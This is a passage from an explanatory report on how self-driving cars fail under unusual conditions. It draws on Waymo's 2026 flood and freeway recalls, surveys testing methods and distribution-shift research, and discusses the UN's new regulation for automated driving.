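Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation with the company's fifth- or sixth-generation system. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as software that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane. In its letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA warns that driving onto a flooded road can cause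 a loss of control.

The sensors therefore picked up the danger, as they had in Tempe, but the later stages did not respond adequately. Training the software on more pictures of flooded roads would not have been enough to fix this, because it already had a suitable warning. The field for the cause is blank in the recall report, so it is unclear whether engineers wrote the rule to slow down or the software learned it from examples.

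Detecting water is also easier than judging its depth, because the surface hides the road below. A small difference in depth can decide whether a car gets through. A watertight 2,200 kg car with an underside of 8 square metres floats when the water reaches 2.2/8 = 0.275 metres above its underside. It loses grip in shallower water, because the water supports part of its weight while the current pushes it sideways.

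The software has to choose without knowing the depth. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, D the harm of driving into impassable water, and S the harm of stopping for water that the car could have crossed. Stopping is the better choice if pD > (1 − p)S, which means

p > S / (S + D).

If D is 50 times S, the car should stop whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose that in ordinary rain only one in 200 of the flooded patches the software flags is impassable. Then p is 0.5%, and the car should slow down. In a flash flood p might be 20%, and the car should stop. This is a form of concept shift, since the same picture of water on a road calls for a different action, and a rule that worked well through many wet days could fail on the first day of real flooding.

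Stopping on a fast road raises S, because another car may hit the robotaxi from behind. This could be why the defect affected only faster roads. But higher speed also makes driving into deep water more dangerous.

Stopping for every puddle also causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*) that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. That is plausible, but the article's only evidence is a video posted on Reddit.

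### Avoiding floods with forecasts and maps

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they could drive. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy.

The recall report describes no change in how a car responds to deep water that it meets on a permitted road, although some press reports called the interim measure a software update. The measure could therefore work only if Waymo knew about the risk before the car arrived.

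A storm in Atlanta exposed this limit on 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood. A weather station in the city measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

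Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the city's newspaper, was riding in another car that got stuck three times. Her account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes three different problems:

- The car first tried to pull over for safety, but chose a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out.
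- About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road "at normal speed", jerked to a stop, and eventually drove out by itself.
- Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane and got stuck, although the water was shallower on the left and cars there were moving easily.

The first incident shows a problem for any system that relies on pulling over when conditions become too difficult, because the place where the car stops must be safe in those conditions too. Waymo said in 2016 that its cars pulled over in severe storms. The second incident may have been a different failure from the one in San Antonio. If the car did not slow down, it may have failed to detect the water or judged it shallow, but one passenger's impression of its speed is not enough to tell which. In the third incident, the movement of the other cars was a good clue to the water's depth, and Waymo had said in 2025 that its system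 drew such inferences from other road users.

Waymo told the newspaper that one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were briefly held up. It did not answer a question about flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main. Limits based on weather would not keep a car from encountering such a flood.

Within days, Waymo paused service in six southern cities, including Atlanta, Houston and San Antonio, because of the floods and forecasts of more rain. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists all six.

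### Two storms in San Francisco

Waymo had more warning of a storm in November 2026, but some of its cars still got stuck. San Francisco's centre received 2.31 inches of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly the city's average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the service at about 11 a.m. According to the mayor, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. One stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote workers moved it to the right-hand lane.

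Several of these cars seem to have been too cautious. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went round it, and another standing in the road with its rider told to stay inside. But CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* mentions a disabled car on a flooded boulevard, and a car that stops only after entering deep water has not avoided the danger. The reports do not give enough detail to tell whether each car stopped unnecessarily or stopped too late.

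Before the next storm, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. A full pause prevents the failure more reliably than reducing the fleet, but it also removes the service when some people want it most. Waymo had cited that demand in 2025 as a reason to build an all-weather car.

### The power cut

In December 2025, a weekend power cut affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle of the junction. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo to take its cars off the streets, and the company paused the service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

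In California, drivers must treat a junction with a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. This is not an especially hard driving problem, and the vehicles in the 2007 Urban Challenge could take turns at such junctions. Waymo's cars sent requests to remote workers to confirm how to proceed. According to SFist, the company said that all the cars sent requests at once and overwhelmed the staff.

A precaution that is sensible for one car can fail for a fleet if too many cars request help at once. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and each request takes one minute of a worker's time. If the cars run into trouble independently, about five will need help at once, and 15 workers will almost always be enough.

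In a power cut, however, the cars all meet dark junctions during the same hour. Suppose each car reaches one after every three minutes of driving. The 15 workers can answer only 15 requests a minute, so the 500 cars get one answer each per 500/15 = 33 minutes. Three of those minutes are driving and one is the answer, so each car waits about 29 minutes at every dark junction. While it waits, it blocks traffic that the other robotaxis and the fire engines need to get through. (The figures are illustrative, not Waymo's.)

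Each car's surroundings had changed only moderately. The larger shift was in the number of cars that needed help at once, which a test of one car at one dead traffic light could not reveal. The weak point was the design assumption that requests to remote staff would arrive more or less independently. More training data for the driving software would have helped only if it had let the cars cross without asking for help.

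Human drivers also cause jams in a power cut, but they decide individually whether to go, while cars that share software and a control centre can all stop for the same reason. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) compares the San Francisco event with one in China in April 2026, when at least a hundred robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic. The simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause there too, though not necessarily a shortage of remote workers.

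### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless passenger service on freeways in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both caused trouble within a year.

The chronology comes mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

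| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | It installs new software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
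| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |

The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, according to the recall report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault would be a planning error similar to the one in San Antonio, because the car may recognise the cones and still drive between them.

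These incidents also came in groups, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If one car misreads a row of cones, others with the same software are likely to repeat the error there until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver's mistake does not make the next driver repeat it.

Waymo's June software was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in one, which limits the damage when the other two measures fail. The company added checks for planned closures and more ways for remote workers to help.

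Cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. On 6 November, one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" and stressing that the new incidents followed Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

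The new incidents show that the June remedy did not eliminate the fault, though it may have reduced it. The recall report describes 13 incidents in April and May, and Rivers counts 11 in October and November, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that Waymo enlarged its Californian service area in August. If its cars were driving many more freeway miles by autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen. Measuring the remedy's effect would require the number of construction zones the cars passed, including those they handled correctly.

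Waymo had a similar problem with stopped school buses. It finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but most of the reported incidents came after that, so NHTSA later began checking whether the fix worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

On 30 November 2026, Rivers reported two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed with software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and as an interim remedy Waymo kept the cars off freeways.

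Restricting the conditions in which the cars operate works better for freeways than for floods. A freeway is mapped and fixed, so the software can reliably keep a car off it. The edge of a flood moves within minutes, and Waymo has to predict where it will be. Waymo can set stricter weather limits to allow for bad predictions, but then it also cancels trips on many days when the streets stay passable.

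### What the safety record covers

These failures come from a fleet with a good published crash record, though the main comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo itself. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. By May 2026, Waymo had data from 170 million driverless miles and said it was 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. That is about the same as a 92% reduction, since 1 − 1/13 = 0.923. Rivers cites a later company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

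Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human driving it uses. Human-driven miles on the same streets at the same times are a fairer standard than a national average. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. This supports the claim that Waymo's cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

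A record of 170 million miles is long enough to measure common crashes well, but still short for measuring deaths. McBride and colleagues used a rate of one death per 69 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, only about 2.5 deaths would be expected in 170 million miles, so chance could easily double or halve the count.

A low overall crash rate is also weak evidence of safety in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a flooded road, people crash equally often on all roads, and robotaxis crash 92% less often than people do on roads that aren't flooded. Even if robotaxis crashed 100 times as often as people on the flooded miles, their overall rate would be 0.9999 × 0.08 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.09 times the human rate, so the company could still report 91% fewer crashes.

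The pauses also remove some of the hardest miles from Waymo's record. Safety improves if people stay at home during a storm because no robotaxi will come, but if they travel with a human driver instead, the risk shows up in the statistics for human drivers. Knudsen finished her trip in Atlanta in an Uber driven by a person.

Several of the failures would not appear in a crash rate. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries. A robotaxi that blocks a junction in a power cut may not hit anything either. California's regulator based its ban on the danger to construction workers when robotaxis repeatedly entered their work areas. That danger can be serious even when the fleet's average crash rate is low.

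## What testing across varied conditions catches, and what it misses

On closed courses, in simulators and with edited images, engineers choose the conditions, so they can repeat a situation exactly but can test only what they have imagined. They could have staged most of the conditions in which Waymo's cars failed, including a coned-off lane and a junction with dead traffic lights, if they had thought of them. For the power cut, they would also have had to imagine hundreds of cars reaching such junctions at once. Testing on public roads can expose cars to situations nobody imagined, but it seldom exposes them to rare ones.

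### Closed courses and public roads

A closed course suits dangerous events that engineers can describe in advance, such as a dummy stepping out from between parked cars or an emergency stop on ice. Because the tyres, brakes and sensors are real, the tests can reveal faults that a simulator leaves out, such as brakes that respond a fraction of a second late. But each run takes time to set up, and the course is a domain of its own, with the same kerbs and dummy and usually good weather. Sprinklers can soak the track, but their drops differ in size from raindrops and scatter laser light differently as a result.

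Driving on public roads is the best way to find hazards nobody has listed, but it is of little use for studying them afterwards because the same scene won't recur. In the guidance *Handling change during operation*, Oxford robotics researcher Gadd notes that seasonal changes in England are not exactly repeatable, yet a vehicle must cope with them.

When a safety driver takes over, engineers also can't see what the car would have done next, so companies replay such moments in simulation. Some also run new software in "shadow mode", where it calculates what it would do while a person or an older version drives. This exposes the software to real conditions without risk, but its mistakes never move the car, so engineers can't see how errors build up. ALVINN's recordings of good human driving didn't show how errors build up either.

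### Images with the weather changed

In a corruption test, engineers add noise, blur, fog or another disturbance to recorded sensor data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern, with 15 disturbances at five strengths each. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same disturbances to three image collections, one of them of street scenes. Standard detectors' scores fell to 30–60% of their original level.

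Such tests take little extra work, because the labels of the original images still apply, and they show how quickly perception deteriorates as one disturbance gets stronger. But they imitate weather only roughly. The standard fog effect lays a cloudy pattern over the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The tests also cover only perception, not how the planner would respond.

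A metamorphic test checks whether the outputs for two inputs are related as expected, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input, as testers normally do. For example, if an engineer adds fog to a picture of a bend, the steering should stay nearly the same because the road is still in the same place.

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *DeepTest*. They took three of the best networks from a steering competition held by Udacity, an online education company, and altered camera images in nine ways, including rain, fog, blur and rotation. A network passed if

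(θ_label − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ_label is the recorded steering angle, θ_altered is the network's answer for the altered image, and MSE is its mean squared error on the original images. If MSE is 4 square degrees and λ is 5, the network may miss by up to √20, or about 4.5 degrees. A lower λ flags harmless wobbles, while a higher one lets dangerous errors through. Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations, many of which they judged potentially fatal.

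DeepTest searched for combinations of image changes that activated as many of a network's units as possible, on the theory that this tests more of the network's behaviour. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined that theory in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They found that trying to activate more units produced less natural images and revealed fewer defects.

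Metamorphic tests can also find faults in lidar object detection. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) added random points to lidar scans outside the road area, which should not affect the detection of objects on the road. As few as ten extra points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, miss an obstacle it had otherwise detected.

Comparing a network's outputs under two conditions is a valid test only if the outputs should match. For speed they often shouldn't, since a careful car slows down in snow. The comparison also misses a mistake that the network makes in both conditions.

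### Simulated and generated scenes

In a simulator, the car's actions change what happens next, so errors can build up as they do on the road. Engineers can rerun one crossing with the pedestrian walking at 30 different speeds, or replay a near miss from real traffic. These tests are good for finding planning faults, such as braking that begins too late. But if the simulator's wet roads do not reflect headlights, a car can pass a test that it would have failed with the reflections included.

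In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes that its cars have rarely or never recorded. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street. Engineers can simulate such scenes without waiting for them to happen. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds.

Developers still have to decide what the car should do in each scene. Waymo could generate scenes of flooded streets about ten weeks before one of its cars drove into a flood, which led to a recall. The company has not said whether it tested its cars in such scenes. The realism of the rarest scenes is also hard to check, because there are few real recordings of events such as tornadoes to compare them with.

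### Covering the combinations

Suppose engineers describe driving conditions by six factors: type of road (5 levels), light (4), weather (6), traffic (5), road surface (4) and state of the sensors (3). That gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 combinations. Some are impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road, but each of the others covers countless scenes.

Engineers can shorten the list by testing every pair of levels together at least once. Weather and road type form 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, and each test covers only one of them, so engineers need at least 30 tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) supports using the shorter list, because one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures in the ordinary software studied.

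The tests can miss a failure that needs three factors together, such as a detector that fails only in snow, at night and with a dirty lens. Weather, light and sensor state have 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so the tests are more likely to miss this failure than catch it. Across all six factors there are 1,773 possible groups of three levels. Each test contains 20 of them, so 30 tests cover at most 600, or about a third. Covering them all would take at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tests.

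Learned driving systems may depend on such combinations more than ordinary software does. Mallak and Maalouf trained one network on snowy winter days, and it succeeded in 98% of runs when one factor changed, 49% when two changed and 40% when three changed. Another network, trained on dry summer days, succeeded in 65%, 50% and 36%. Tests that changed one factor at a time would have put the winter network far ahead, although the two were about equal once two factors changed. Part of the drop may come from which conditions were included in each average.

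### What failure-free miles show

If a car has a probability p of failing on any given mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of covering n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Turned round, n miles without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

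Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

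Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To measure the rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

The calculation also assumes that the software and the mix of driving conditions stay the same. Companies change their software every few weeks, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again with each version. The mix of conditions matters even more for domain shift, because 100 million failure-free miles are much stronger evidence of safety in common conditions than in rare ones.

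| Share of the miles in a condition | Miles in that condition | Failure rates ruled out: above about one in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000,000 | 33 million miles |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 330,000 miles |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 3,300 miles |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 33 miles |

A condition that makes up 0.01% of driving could therefore cause a failure every 4,000 miles driven in it without contradicting the record. A company that deliberately tests for 10,000 miles in that condition learns as much about it as it would from 100 million ordinary miles, but the company has to know which condition to test.

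### Whether artificial corruptions predict real shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificial corruptions, and others used real photographs collected in a different way or from other sources.

More accurate models tend to do better on every kind of image, so the researchers first removed that effect. They defined effective robustness as

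ρ = accuracy on the shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images),

where β is the accuracy on shifted images that a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would have. If standard models that score 76% on ordinary images typically score 63% on shifted ones, a model that scores 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Models with high effective robustness on artificial corruptions usually had little or none on the real shifts. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that often helped, and its effect was uneven.

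These results concern photographs of everyday objects, and the real shifts did not specifically include fog or rain. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, finding that some artificial changes to the training images improved results on real shifts, although no method helped on all of them. Models that performed better on artificially blurred images also performed better on photographs that were really blurred.

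Both findings can be true if a corruption test predicts performance in a real condition only when it reproduces that condition's physical effect. Software can imitate blur accurately, but rain also changes reflections, road markings and how other drivers behave. The 2026 weather experiments support this explanation, because adding elaborate synthetic weather to the training images barely improved performance in real rain and snow. A good score on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that a car is ready for a storm, though a poor score is still a useful warning.

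### Equal scores and different failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same image classifier on the same data. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the training images. On the ordinary test, they all scored about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On pixelated images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A copy that did well on pixelated images was hardly more likely than the others to do well on low-contrast ones.

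Training can produce many networks that fit the data equally well but may rely on different features. ALVINN, for example, could steer by lane markings or by the grass beside them. The ordinary test does not distinguish between such networks, so a company that retrains its network with a new random seed should repeat the tests in unusual conditions, even if the ordinary score has not changed.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two steering networks with the same average error on recorded images could differ dramatically in how well they drove in a simulator. The average error does not show whether a network makes many small mistakes or a few large ones at junctions.

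Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested many models and datasets in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy after a shift, often in a nearly straight line. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for medical images from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases where it reversed. Ordinary accuracy is thus a fair guide to which of two models will perform better elsewhere only when the gap between them is large.

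### Building to a known test

Engineers who know the test can improve a vehicle's score without improving how it drives elsewhere. Sandstorm's team did this openly in 2004 by adding a module for the speedway's moving obstacle, then removing the module before the race. Volkswagen cheated on the official emissions test with software that recognised the test and cut its diesel cars' pollution only while the test was running.

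Reusing the same scenarios to choose between software versions can inflate the best version's score, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 100 scenarios, and each version's true success rate is 90%. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the best version will probably score about 95%. On 100 new scenarios, it will score about 90%.

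The benefit of training on the tested disturbance can be even narrower. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on images with one kind of noise until they outperformed people on it. The networks still did very badly on other kinds, including noise that people would see as similar.

However, reusing a test does not always ruin it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection researchers had used for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept almost the same ranking. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost their lead. Small differences in how the images were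 chosen more likely caused the drop. An examiner can guard against both problems by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken component, sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. For a known unsafe scenario, the engineers can change the design or exclude the conditions from the operational design domain. To find unknown unsafe scenarios, they need methods that don't start from a list of known ones, such as long road tests, randomly varied simulations and studies of other companies' crashes. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, not proof that no unknown hazards remain.

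A team can roughly estimate how much it has yet to find by counting the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind as N₁/N, where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a team has logged 400 surprising events and 60 of them are each the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 60/400 = 15% chance of being a new kind. The estimate holds only while the cars keep driving in the same mixture of conditions.

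*The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, argues that whether more driving removes the danger depends on how the risk is spread across kinds of hazard. One fleet might face 100 kinds, each occurring once per million miles, while another faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Both meet a hazard every 10,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles, the first fleet has almost certainly met every kind, and its engineers can fix them all. The second has met only about 1% of the kinds, so fixing those leaves 99% of its risk.

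### Recognising unfamiliar input

A car may be able to detect conditions it can't handle. Gadd argues that this is hugely beneficial even if nothing else helps, and that the system should also identify which part of the image is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection attempts both while the car is driving.

Gadd describes a method that trains a network to label the pixels of street scenes and to mark those that belong to none of its classes. The researchers took patches from unlabelled images online and pasted them into driving scenes. They didn't need to label the patches, because the network only had to learn that they were unknown. The method's weakness is that real unfamiliar objects may not look like pasted patches.

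A detector's AUROC score is the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5*. On ImageNet, the simplest detector, which treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, scored about 85% on images very different from the training data and about 76% on images similar to it. More elaborate methods often did better, but no method was best in every test.

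Most tests of these detectors use new kinds of object rather than familiar objects in new weather. When Zhang and colleagues added familiar objects in changed conditions, which the detectors were supposed to accept, the detectors did much worse because they often confused a change in appearance with a new object. A detector in a car may therefore flag every wet street but miss an unusual obstacle on a dry one.

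Some methods that estimate how probable an image is fail by rating unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, where models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than their training pictures.

A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar images raises 360 false alarms an hour. The software can wait until ten images in a row are flagged, but neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the detector tends to make the same error on all of them. Waiting also takes a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres.

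### Stopping safely and expanding in stages

Once a car detects conditions it can't handle, it needs a safe response. For some changes, the response can be gradual. Gadd shows that a lidar's range shrinks as rain increases from none to 9 and then 17 millimetres an hour. A car can slow down enough to stop within that shorter range. If that isn't enough, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping out of the way of traffic.

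Stopping safely also requires judgement. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her forward. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the safe action was to stay still.

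Staged deployment limits the harm from faults that testing has missed. A company begins with safety drivers, few cars and easy conditions, and expands after a set number of miles without serious trouble. If a fault causes one crash per 100,000 miles, 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have one crash about every 20 days, so the company could stop after the first. A fleet of 4,000 cars would have four crashes a day.

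But a stage reveals only the faults that its conditions can trigger. A pilot that runs from May to September provides no evidence about snow. Fifty cars would also have been too few to overwhelm Waymo's remote staff in a power cut.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed identical sets of rules in two votes, one under a 1958 international agreement and one under a 1998 agreement with different members. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement and voted only under the 1998 one.

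The rules were not yet in force under the 1958 agreement at the start of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both predicted that they would take effect in about a month. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will take effect at the end of January 2027, provisionally as UN Regulation No. 185. A manufacturer will still need an approval authority in a member country to approve its vehicle.

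The 1998 agreement leaves more to each country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members are expected to start adding some or all of the rules to national law, but can decline if they explain why in writing.

The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after deployment and fit a recorder for safety data. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that manufacturers submit a safety case instead of meeting a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits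 or further tests.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as three kinds of evidence. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that no single method is sufficient, which is sensible because each method misses different problems.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the requirement that the maker explain how it chose scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", where ODD is the operational design domain. The maker must also set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used, and cover normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. Assessors judge the combined coverage of all three kinds of testing.

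Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven are not evidence. Real-world results do count as evidence under the passages it quotes, though a mileage total alone would not be enough. The company also says that targets will vary between programmes, so in the example with six factors, one maker could aim to cover every pair of conditions and another every group of three. The assessor would then have to decide whether 30 tests or 150 were reasonable. Guidance on how to interpret the rules was still a draft in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

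Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to the draft on similar grounds. It argued that "competent and careful human driver" means little without objective criteria, and warned that safety cases could become unchecked statements by manufacturers, especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after a problem appears. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

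The European Commission already required makers to document that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios". China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard requires the vehicle to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if a human who is supposed to take over does not, and to be able to change lanes to complete it.

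Neither the UN rules nor the Chinese standard would have covered every case in the earlier investigations. Foretellix notes that Regulation No. 185 excludes driver assistance, so a system like Tesla's falls under a separate regulation.

Consumer Reports also asked NHTSA to collect better data after deployment. Companies would report whether a car was outside its operational design domain at the time of an incident, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Regulators could not calculate an incident rate for fog or flooded roads from total mileage alone.
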